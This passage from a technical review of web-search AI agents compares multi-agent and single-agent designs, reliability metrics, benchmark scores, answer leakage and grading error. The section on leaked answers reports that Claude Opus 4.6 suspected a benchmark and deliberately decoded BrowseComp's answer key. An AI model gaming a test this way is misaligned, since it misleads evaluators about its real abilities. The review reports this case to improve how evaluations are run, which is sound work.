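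The developers suggest that the extra decisions in a more complex system can interfere with planning. They also noticed that agents often stopped after only a few searches. A compulsory check for missing items might help, probably more on VeriWeb, where answers average 5.7 items, than on BrowseComp, where the agent needs a single fact.

### Training a team's behaviour into one model

Running a team of agents takes a lot of computation because the agents have to pass information to one another. In *Chain-of-Agents*, researchers at the phone company OPPO trained one model to do the work of a team. They ran an existing team called OAgents on a set of tasks and recorded which agent acted at each step, along with its reasoning and output. They turned the record of each successful run into a single training trajectory. Zhu and colleagues trained Marco on its team's records in much the same way.

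The training data excluded trajectories with fewer than five steps and included extra copies of those in which the team doubted an answer and then corrected it. The model learned first from about 7,600 of these web examples and then through reinforcement learning on about 10,400 questions. It keeps the team's roles but no longer follows a fixed order, so it can choose at each step whether to plan, search, open a page, run code, reflect or verify.

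| System | Underlying model | GAIA | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAgents, the original team | GPT-4.1 | 58.3% | 13.7% |
| Chain-of-Agents, imitation only | Qwen2.5-32B | 50.5% | 10.0% |
| Chain-of-Agents, with reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-32B | 55.3% | 11.1% |
| WebSailor, an ordinary ReAct agent | Qwen2.5-32B | 53.2% | 10.5% |

The single model scored within about three GAIA questions of the team it learned from, even though the team used GPT-4.1. It also reportedly used 84.6% fewer tokens than traditional teams. These results are a good argument for moving a team's behaviour into one model when cost matters.

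The evidence that the roles help is weaker. WebSailor starts from the same model and has no separate roles, yet it answered only about two fewer questions correctly on GAIA and eight fewer of BrowseComp's 1,266. The gap was larger after imitation training alone, when the agent with roles scored 50.5% on GAIA and WebSailor scored 46.6%, but the two agents learned from different questions. Published scores also depend on the test setup. When Nguyen and colleagues ran WebSailor and blocked websites that host benchmark answers, it scored 44.0% on GAIA instead of the published 53.2%.

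A model can also choose how to work before it starts. *A²FM* presents one that learns to pick a suitable mode for each task, because models trained for reasoning or for tool use tend to think too long or make too many tool calls on simple questions. This could save effort on easy questions, but the choice can't take account of what the model later finds on a page.

### Choosing the workflow during the task

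EvoMAS chooses which agents to use at each stage. A planner keeps a list of sub-tasks and picks the current one. A small trained program, called the adapter, then chooses the agents to work on it. An evaluator judges the result, and the software updates a written record of what the agents have found and what is still missing. The adapter reads this record before choosing agents for the next stage.

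The full pool has seven kinds of agent, including ones that answer from memory, search the web, improve a draft, or signal that the work should stop. The adapter arranges agents in up to three layers, and each layer passes all its output to the next. For each layer, it gives every agent a probability and draws agents until their probabilities add up to at least a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.7 and the adapter first draws a web searcher with a probability of 0.8, that agent works alone. If four agents have 0.25 each, the adapter draws three. The system therefore tends to use more agents when the choice of agent is less certain. Training changes only the adapter, which gets a reward when the final answer is right.

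In one GAIA task, the system had to work out how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon at its closest approach. It chose new agents for each part, first to find his pace, then the distance, and then to do the calculation.

EvoMAS's planner can add, remove or reorder sub-tasks after repeated failures or an unexpected obstacle, which a fixed workflow can't do. But EvoMAS might still get the bridge question wrong, because its evaluator has instructions to judge only the current sub-task. The sub-task "Find when the footbridge opened" would count as a success, so the planner might not change the plan.

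Xu, Ke and colleagues compared EvoMAS with single models and with methods that design a workflow before the task starts and then keep it. Two of those methods, G-Designer and MaAS, tied for the best score.

| System | GAIA level 1 | GAIA level 2 | Humanity's Last Exam | DeepResearcher questions | Right answers, of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 22.2% | 7.1% | 30% | 60% | 12 |
| G-Designer or MaAS | 22.2% | 7.1% | 50% | 60% | 14 |
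| EvoMAS, four kinds of agent | 55.6% | 14.2% | 40% | 70% | 18 |
| EvoMAS, seven kinds of agent | 66.7% | 42.9% | 60% | 90% | 27 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages. The last two tests have 10 questions each, and the GAIA scores are consistent with sets of 9 and 14 questions. A lead of 13 questions out of 43 is probably not all chance, but its size is very uncertain. With four kinds of agent, the lead is only four questions. Adding three more kinds, including one that operates a browser, produced nine more correct answers, so much of the full system's advantage may come from having better agents to choose from.

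The comparison uses the same models and, where applicable, the same limits on stages and tool calls. But the other methods follow their original designs, so they may have different agents and tools. EvoMAS's evaluator can also do web research, which could improve the answers even if the workflow never changed. In a separate experiment, Xu, Ke and colleagues kept the workflow fixed and added only the planner, the evaluator and the written record. Accuracy rose on both GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam. Some of EvoMAS's gain therefore comes from keeping better track of the task, which a fixed workflow can also do.

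EvoMAS has also had little success on the hardest searches. Xu, Ke and colleagues set aside four BrowseComp questions for testing, and a system whose training reward depended only on final answers got none of them right. It got its first right answer only when the reward also included the evaluator's judgements.

None of these studies runs the same model, with the same tools and budget, both in a fixed workflow and as a free agent, though EvoMAS comes closest to a fair comparison. A fair test would also give both versions the same checks and the same record of earlier findings. It should report separately on questions where a page contradicts the first plan, because a free agent should have its largest advantage there.

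## Testing how reliable an agent is

A BrowseComp score is the share of questions that an agent answers correctly, often from a single attempt at each. Anyone who plans to rely on the agent also needs to know whether it would give the same answer again, whether its sources support that answer, and whether it reports when it has found no answer. Two agents with the same score can differ on all three, as in this invented example.

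| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over four runs | 60% | 60% |
| Questions right in all four runs | 52% | 15% |
| Right answers that the cited pages support | 95% | 55% |
| Failed attempts that end in "not found" | 70% | 5% |

In an average run of 100 questions, Agent A gives 12 wrong answers and Agent B gives 38, because A usually reports that its search failed.

### What an average leaves out

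*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) introduces a benchmark of the same name that tests recent facts, and also reports enough results on the older BrowseComp to estimate agents' consistency. Over four BrowseComp runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 61.4% and MiniMax M2.5 averaged 60.4%. But MiniMax M2.5 answered more questions correctly at least once (a pass@4 of 73.0%, against 69.8%), so it repeated its correct answers less often.

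Let $a$ be the share of questions that MiniMax M2.5 got right in all four runs. On average, it was right in $4 \times 0.604 = 2.42$ runs per question, and all of these came from the 73% of questions that it got right at least once. Apart from the share $a$, those questions had between one and three right runs each, so

$$4a + (0.73 - a) \;\le\; 2.42 \;\le\; 4a + 3(0.73 - a).$$

This puts $a$ between 23% and 56%. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the range is 36% to 59%. The calculation assumes that the averages and the pass@4 figures come from the same runs. We therefore can't tell from an average of 60% whether the agent is dependable on about a quarter of the questions or on more than half.

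The average also doesn't measure whether the cited sources support the answer. Graders usually compare only the final answer with an answer key, so an agent that remembers the answer and cites an irrelevant page gets full marks. To check the sources, a person or a model has to open the cited pages and compare them with each clue, as Zhao and colleagues' verifier does.

Most scores treat "not found" as a wrong answer. OpenRouter's *BrowseComp*, a test by a company that sells access to many models, gives zero for both. Under that rule, an agent with even a 5% chance of being right should guess. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $\lambda$ points, and "not found" scores zero. If the agent's chance of being right is $q$, guessing pays only when

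$$q - \lambda(1-q) > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 4$, the agent should answer only if it is more than 80% sure.

A more accurate model isn't necessarily better at admitting uncertainty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model is more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but invents facts slightly more often. A model that declines fewer questions can easily get both more right and more wrong. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 answered confidently even though it was unsure.

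### Scores in late 2026

OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares four models on BrowseComp. The table adds two teams of agents and two other systems. Most of the added scores come from Steel.dev, a site that collects published scores and the setups behind them.

| System | BrowseComp | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, team of ten agents | 93.6% | July |
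| GPT-5.6 Sol, team of four agents | 92.2% | July |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | September |
| Kimi K3 (open model) | 91.2% | July |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | July |
| MiroThinker-H1 | 88.2% | March |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% | September |

In March, MiroMind reported a score for MiroThinker-H1 that was higher than the 85.9% Google had reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the 82.7% OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. By late September, AREX-2, an open agent with only 27 billion parameters, had reached 84.0%.

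The top scores on BrowseComp have little room left to improve. Zhao and colleagues found faults in 5% of the questions they checked in BrowseComp-Plus, which takes its questions from BrowseComp. If the rest of BrowseComp's questions are similar, an agent that never made a mistake might score only a little over 95%.

### How much the harness and budget matter

OpenRouter kept the model fixed and changed the search setup. The models could read only excerpts from search results and couldn't open pages or run code. These scores all come from runs using the same search service, Perplexity.

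| Limit on search turns | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.8% | 46.3% | 33.7% |
| 5 | 66.5% | 65.2% | 57.0% |
| 25 | 89.0% | 82.4% | 74.0% |

Claude Opus 5 scored 53 points higher at the highest turn limit than at the lowest. The limit also changed the ranking, since GPT-5.6 Sol was 10 points ahead of Claude Opus 5 with one turn and nearly 7 behind with 25. Scores are lower at one turn partly because some runs end before the model has given any answer, as in an example OpenRouter published.

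A cheaper model can outscore an expensive one if it is allowed more turns. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 77.0% with 25 turns at about 8 cents per question, while Opus 5 scored 66.5% with five turns at 51 cents. DeepSeek was tested on only 100 questions, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

The choice of search service mattered less. With 25 turns, Opus 5 scored between 82.2% and 89.0% across three services. The number of questions varied between configurations, so the questions may explain some of that difference.

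The harness can affect an agent's score more than the search service does. *LiveBrowseComp* ran models in a plain harness that didn't summarize or clear the context when it filled up. The models' developers report much higher scores for the same models.

| Model | Plain harness | Developer's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 83.4% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 85.9% | 18.9 |
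| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 79.3% | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 82.7% | 10.6 |

The developers' setups differ in several ways, but context management probably explains much of the gap. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored 69.0% in its developer's tests when the harness condensed old material, and 78.6% when it discarded the history and continued. The same model scored between 35.0% and 48.2% in the study of long contexts described earlier.

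In Anthropic's tests of a pre-release version of Opus 5, a team of ten agents scored 3.1 points more than the best single agent. The team was also nearly six times as fast as a single agent with a budget of 10 million tokens, though it cost more.

The four best single-agent scores range from 90.4% to 91.5%. Changing Opus 5's search service affects its score by much more than that, so the order of those four is weak evidence about which model searches best. OpenAI also reports each model's highest score at any effort setting, which favours models tested at more settings.

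### Answers from memory

An agent can also score well on old questions because its model already knows the answers. People wrote BrowseComp's questions to require long searches, but when *LiveBrowseComp* tested six models on them without any tools, pass@4 ranged from 20.4% to 44.5%. Pass@4 counts a question as correct if at least one of four attempts is right, so a single attempt would score lower.

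The researchers then gave models a search tool for BrowseComp-Plus and removed every document that supported the right answer. Average pass@4 was 26.1% with no tools and 6.2% with this search tool. MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The paper concludes that agents tend to guess an answer from memory and use search mainly to confirm it.

The result has other possible explanations. Some of the remaining documents looked relevant but didn't contain the answer, and these could have misled the agents. An agent may also decline to give a guess it finds no support for, which is often the right thing to do but scores zero here. The experiment shows that agents don't simply fall back on memory when a search fails, but it doesn't show that their successful searches only confirm what they already knew.

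A third test examined where the agents' queries came from. For every model, more than half of the queries relied on information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. The share rose above 60% late in the search. When a search did return supporting evidence, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. An agent may have to guess a name before it can check it, but such low use of evidence suggests that the agents rely heavily on their own ideas.

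Each of the 335 questions in *LiveBrowseComp* depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The benchmark takes these facts from sources such as earthquake records, sports results and lists of software vulnerabilities, and leaves out widely reported events. Without tools, every model scored below 2%.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
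| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

Across all 11 models, the drop ranged from 14 to 36 points. The abstract gives a range of 25 to 40, but the paper's table doesn't support that. DeepSeek V3.2 came last on BrowseComp and sixth on the new questions.

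To check whether the new questions were harder, the researchers had people try both sets. The participants solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. This is good evidence that memory explains much of the drop, though recent facts may still be harder to find with the agents' search tool.

The benchmark loses this protection as models learn newer facts. It dates from around May 2026, and Opus 5's training data already extend to that month.

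### Answers leaked online

Some BrowseComp answers are on the web because papers and data sites reproduce the questions. Anthropic's blocklist for Opus 5 covers the benchmark's own files, several papers about it, and all of Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. It also blocks any page containing the word "browsecomp". A page that gives a question and its answer without naming the benchmark could still get through. For its comparison of teams and single agents, Anthropic therefore had a model and other software scan the finished runs and counted any flagged answer as wrong.

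A blocklist also has to deal with agents that deliberately look for the answers, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it decoded BrowseComp's answer key. According to pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, which summarizes Anthropic's account, the model suspected that the question came from a benchmark only after a long, ordinary search, when it noticed that the question seemed contrived. Of the 11 cases that Anthropic flagged in its multi-agent runs, two were of this kind and most were ordinary leaks. Encoding the answers helps keep them out of training data, but it didn't stop an agent that was deliberately looking for them.

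The leaks barely affected the score. When Anthropic blocked them and reran the 11 problems, Opus 4.6 still solved eight, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Counting all 11 as wrong would have lowered the score by only 0.9 points.

Leaks could become more common, though, because each test on the live web can leave traces for later agents to find. Anthropic found that some commercial websites had turned earlier agents' search queries into permanent web addresses.

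### A web that keeps changing

Pages disappear and search engines change their rankings, so nobody can repeat a live-web test exactly. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed collection of documents so that researchers can change one part of the system and keep everything else the same.

GPT-5 scored 55.9% when it searched the collection with BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. It scored 70.1%, with fewer searches, when it used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that compares texts by meaning. On the live web, a developer might have credited that 14-point gain to the agent instead of the search method. The agent still matters more, since Search-R1 scored only 3.86% with BM25.

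A fixed collection keeps the questions and documents the same, but each new generation of models is more likely to know the answers. Recent questions avoid this problem but depend on pages that may soon change. *LiveBrowseComp* partly addresses this by archiving snapshots of the benchmark. The fixed collection is probably better for comparing search methods, but testing how an agent will do on unfamiliar questions requires new ones.

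### Harder and broader tests

For *HyperBrowseComp*, Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026) collected 423 questions in 13 languages from native or highly proficient speakers. About 64% of the questions need something other than text, such as a video, a map or a scanned book. One German question starts from a video of a truck-driving game. The agent has to find the moment when the player comments on a speed-limit sign, identify the real street, spot a bank nearby, and look up a figure in that bank's pay report for 2010.

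The researchers removed 77 questions that models could answer without the web. The best of the five models they tested correctly answered less than a third of the rest, and there were 244 questions that none of the five solved using its provider's own search tool. Three of the models also ran with Exa, an outside search service.

| Model | Provider's own search | Exa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31.7% | 22.2% |
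| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.5% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.1% | 26.7% |

Switching the search tool to Exa moved GPT-5.6 Sol from last to first. It also used about 21 times as many tokens with Exa, so some of its gain may come from reading more. The Gemini models also used far more tokens with Exa, but they did worse. Aji and colleagues suggest that the Gemini models work best with Google's own services, such as YouTube. Videos are a source for 39% of the questions, so the benchmark partly measures access to video.

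The agents could take at most 25 steps, and a higher limit might raise the scores. People also found the questions hard. On a sample of 30, native speakers got 15 right and Gemini 3.7 Flash got 13, but they had only eight correct answers in common. Half of the human attempts took longer than 55 minutes.

DeepSearchQA tests whether an agent can find everything on a list, which BrowseComp can't test because each of its questions has only one answer. DeepSearchQA has 900 questions across 17 fields, and Anthropic reports the average F1 score, calculated here from list items instead of words. Suppose a list has ten items and the agent returns eight, six of them right. Precision is 6/8, recall is 6/10, and F1 is 0.67. An average F1 of 0.9 could mean that nine lists in ten were perfect or that every list had a mistake, so someone who needs complete lists also needs to know how many were entirely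 right.

### Sampling error

A different set of questions would have produced a slightly different score. If an agent answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this chance variation, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For an agent that scores 17% on 200 questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.17 \times 0.83/200} = 0.027$, or 2.7 points. Marco's score on a BrowseComp sample of that size rose 0.8 points after reinforcement learning. This is less than a third of the standard error, so the gain alone doesn't show that training improved the agent. Detecting a true difference that small between two separate samples would take about 17,000 questions per agent, more than 13 times as many as BrowseComp has.

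| Result | Questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on BrowseComp, 91.5% | 1,266 | 0.8 points |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenRouter's test, 89.0% | 573 | 1.3 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash on HyperBrowseComp, 31.7% | 423 | 2.3 points |
| People on HyperBrowseComp, 50% | 30 | 9.1 points |

A score usually falls within two standard errors of the true value, so OpenRouter's 89.0% is consistent with a true value of about 86% to 91%.

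A comparison is more precise when both agents answer the same questions, because only the questions on which their results differ affect the gap. If $b$ of $n$ questions change from wrong to right and $c$ change from right to wrong, the standard error of the gain is roughly $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. With $b = 11$, $c = 9$ and $n = 200$, the gain is 1 point with a standard error of 2.2 points, so it could easily be due to chance too.

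Repeating the runs helps, but only up to a point. Let $p_i$ be the agent's chance of getting question $i$ right. With $k$ runs per question,

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathrm{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{k}\right).$$

The first term comes from the choice of questions, and more runs don't reduce it. The second comes from the agent's inconsistency. If the two are equal in the 17% example with a single run, four runs reduce the standard error from 2.7 to 2.1 points, and it can't fall below 1.9 however many runs are added. After a few runs, the money is better spent on new questions.

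### Automated grading

Most deep-search tests use a language model as the judge, because exact matching rejects correct answers that are formatted differently. OpenRouter, for example, uses GPT-4.1.

Using a model as the judge works well for short answers. Aji and colleagues had each model grade its own answers, which could have favoured some models, but trying other judges changed the scores by at most 0.8 points. Reports are much harder to grade. In the DRACO benchmark, a model marks research reports against experts' criteria. Anthropic notes that changing the judge can shift DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points, though the order of the systems stays the same.

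Small error rates matter most when an agent is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. If the judge rejects a share $r$ of right answers and accepts a share $w$ of wrong ones, an agent with true accuracy $p$ gets a score of

$$p(1-r) + (1-p)w.$$

With both rates at 2%, an agent that is right 90% of the time scores 88.4%, and one that is right 10% of the time scores 11.6%. The better agent's 1.6-point loss is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the four best single-agent scores on BrowseComp.

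Other parts of the grading process can also go wrong. In earlier DRACO tests, Claude models had to put their reports between two markers. At high effort they sometimes left the markers out, and their complete reports were scored as if they were empty. Anthropic now has the model save its report to a file. Crashes also make scores harder to interpret. When Aji and colleagues ran Gemini 3.7 Flash in the OWL multi-agent framework, 93 of the 423 runs failed. Accuracy was 17.7% with these counted as wrong and 22.7% with them left out. The lower figure better reflects a user's experience, since a crash gives no answer, but the higher one is a better guide to what the model could do in a more stable harness.

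A judge with only the answer key also can't detect a fault in the key, so it would reject the second Barbara Hodgson book even though that book fits every clue.

### A test procedure

Suppose a company wants to choose between two agents for its researchers. A reasonable test would go as follows.

1. Fix the budget before the first run. Both agents should have the same limits on tool calls, tokens and time, and the same blocklist. If the company can choose the search service, both should use the same one. Testing at a low and a high limit is worth the extra cost, because the ranking may change.

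2. Write about 300 new questions of the kind the researchers ask, with answers that depend on recent facts. Try each one without tools and drop any that a model can already answer. Then add about 60 questions with no answer, for example by changing a clue so that nothing fits. It is hard to be sure that nothing fits, so these should rely on complete lists, such as a league's results for one season.

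3. Run every question four times. Report the average with its standard error, the share of questions right in all four runs, and the share with no right answer. On the 60 questions without an answer, report how often each agent says so. Count crashes as failures, but list them separately.

4. Check the evidence by hand for about 100 right answers from each agent, opening the cited pages and comparing them with the question. Liu and Zhu's comparison of six agents could use marked documents for this, but new questions on the live web have none. Read some of the wrong answers too, because a few may show that the key is at fault.

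5. Report the cost and time per question, and keep the trajectories.

The plan requires 1,440 attempts per agent at each budget. At OpenRouter's prices, with 25 turns, these cost about $1,430 for Claude Opus 5 and $110 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, plus wages for the people who write the questions and check the evidence. With 300 questions, the standard error of each average is at most 2.9 points, so the test can detect a 10-point difference but not a 2-point one.

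Developers often release an agent's code but not the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce its results. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate scientific research. 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released seeds or run records. Code alone isn't enough to reproduce the results of an agent that searches the live web, because the pages may have changed since the original run.
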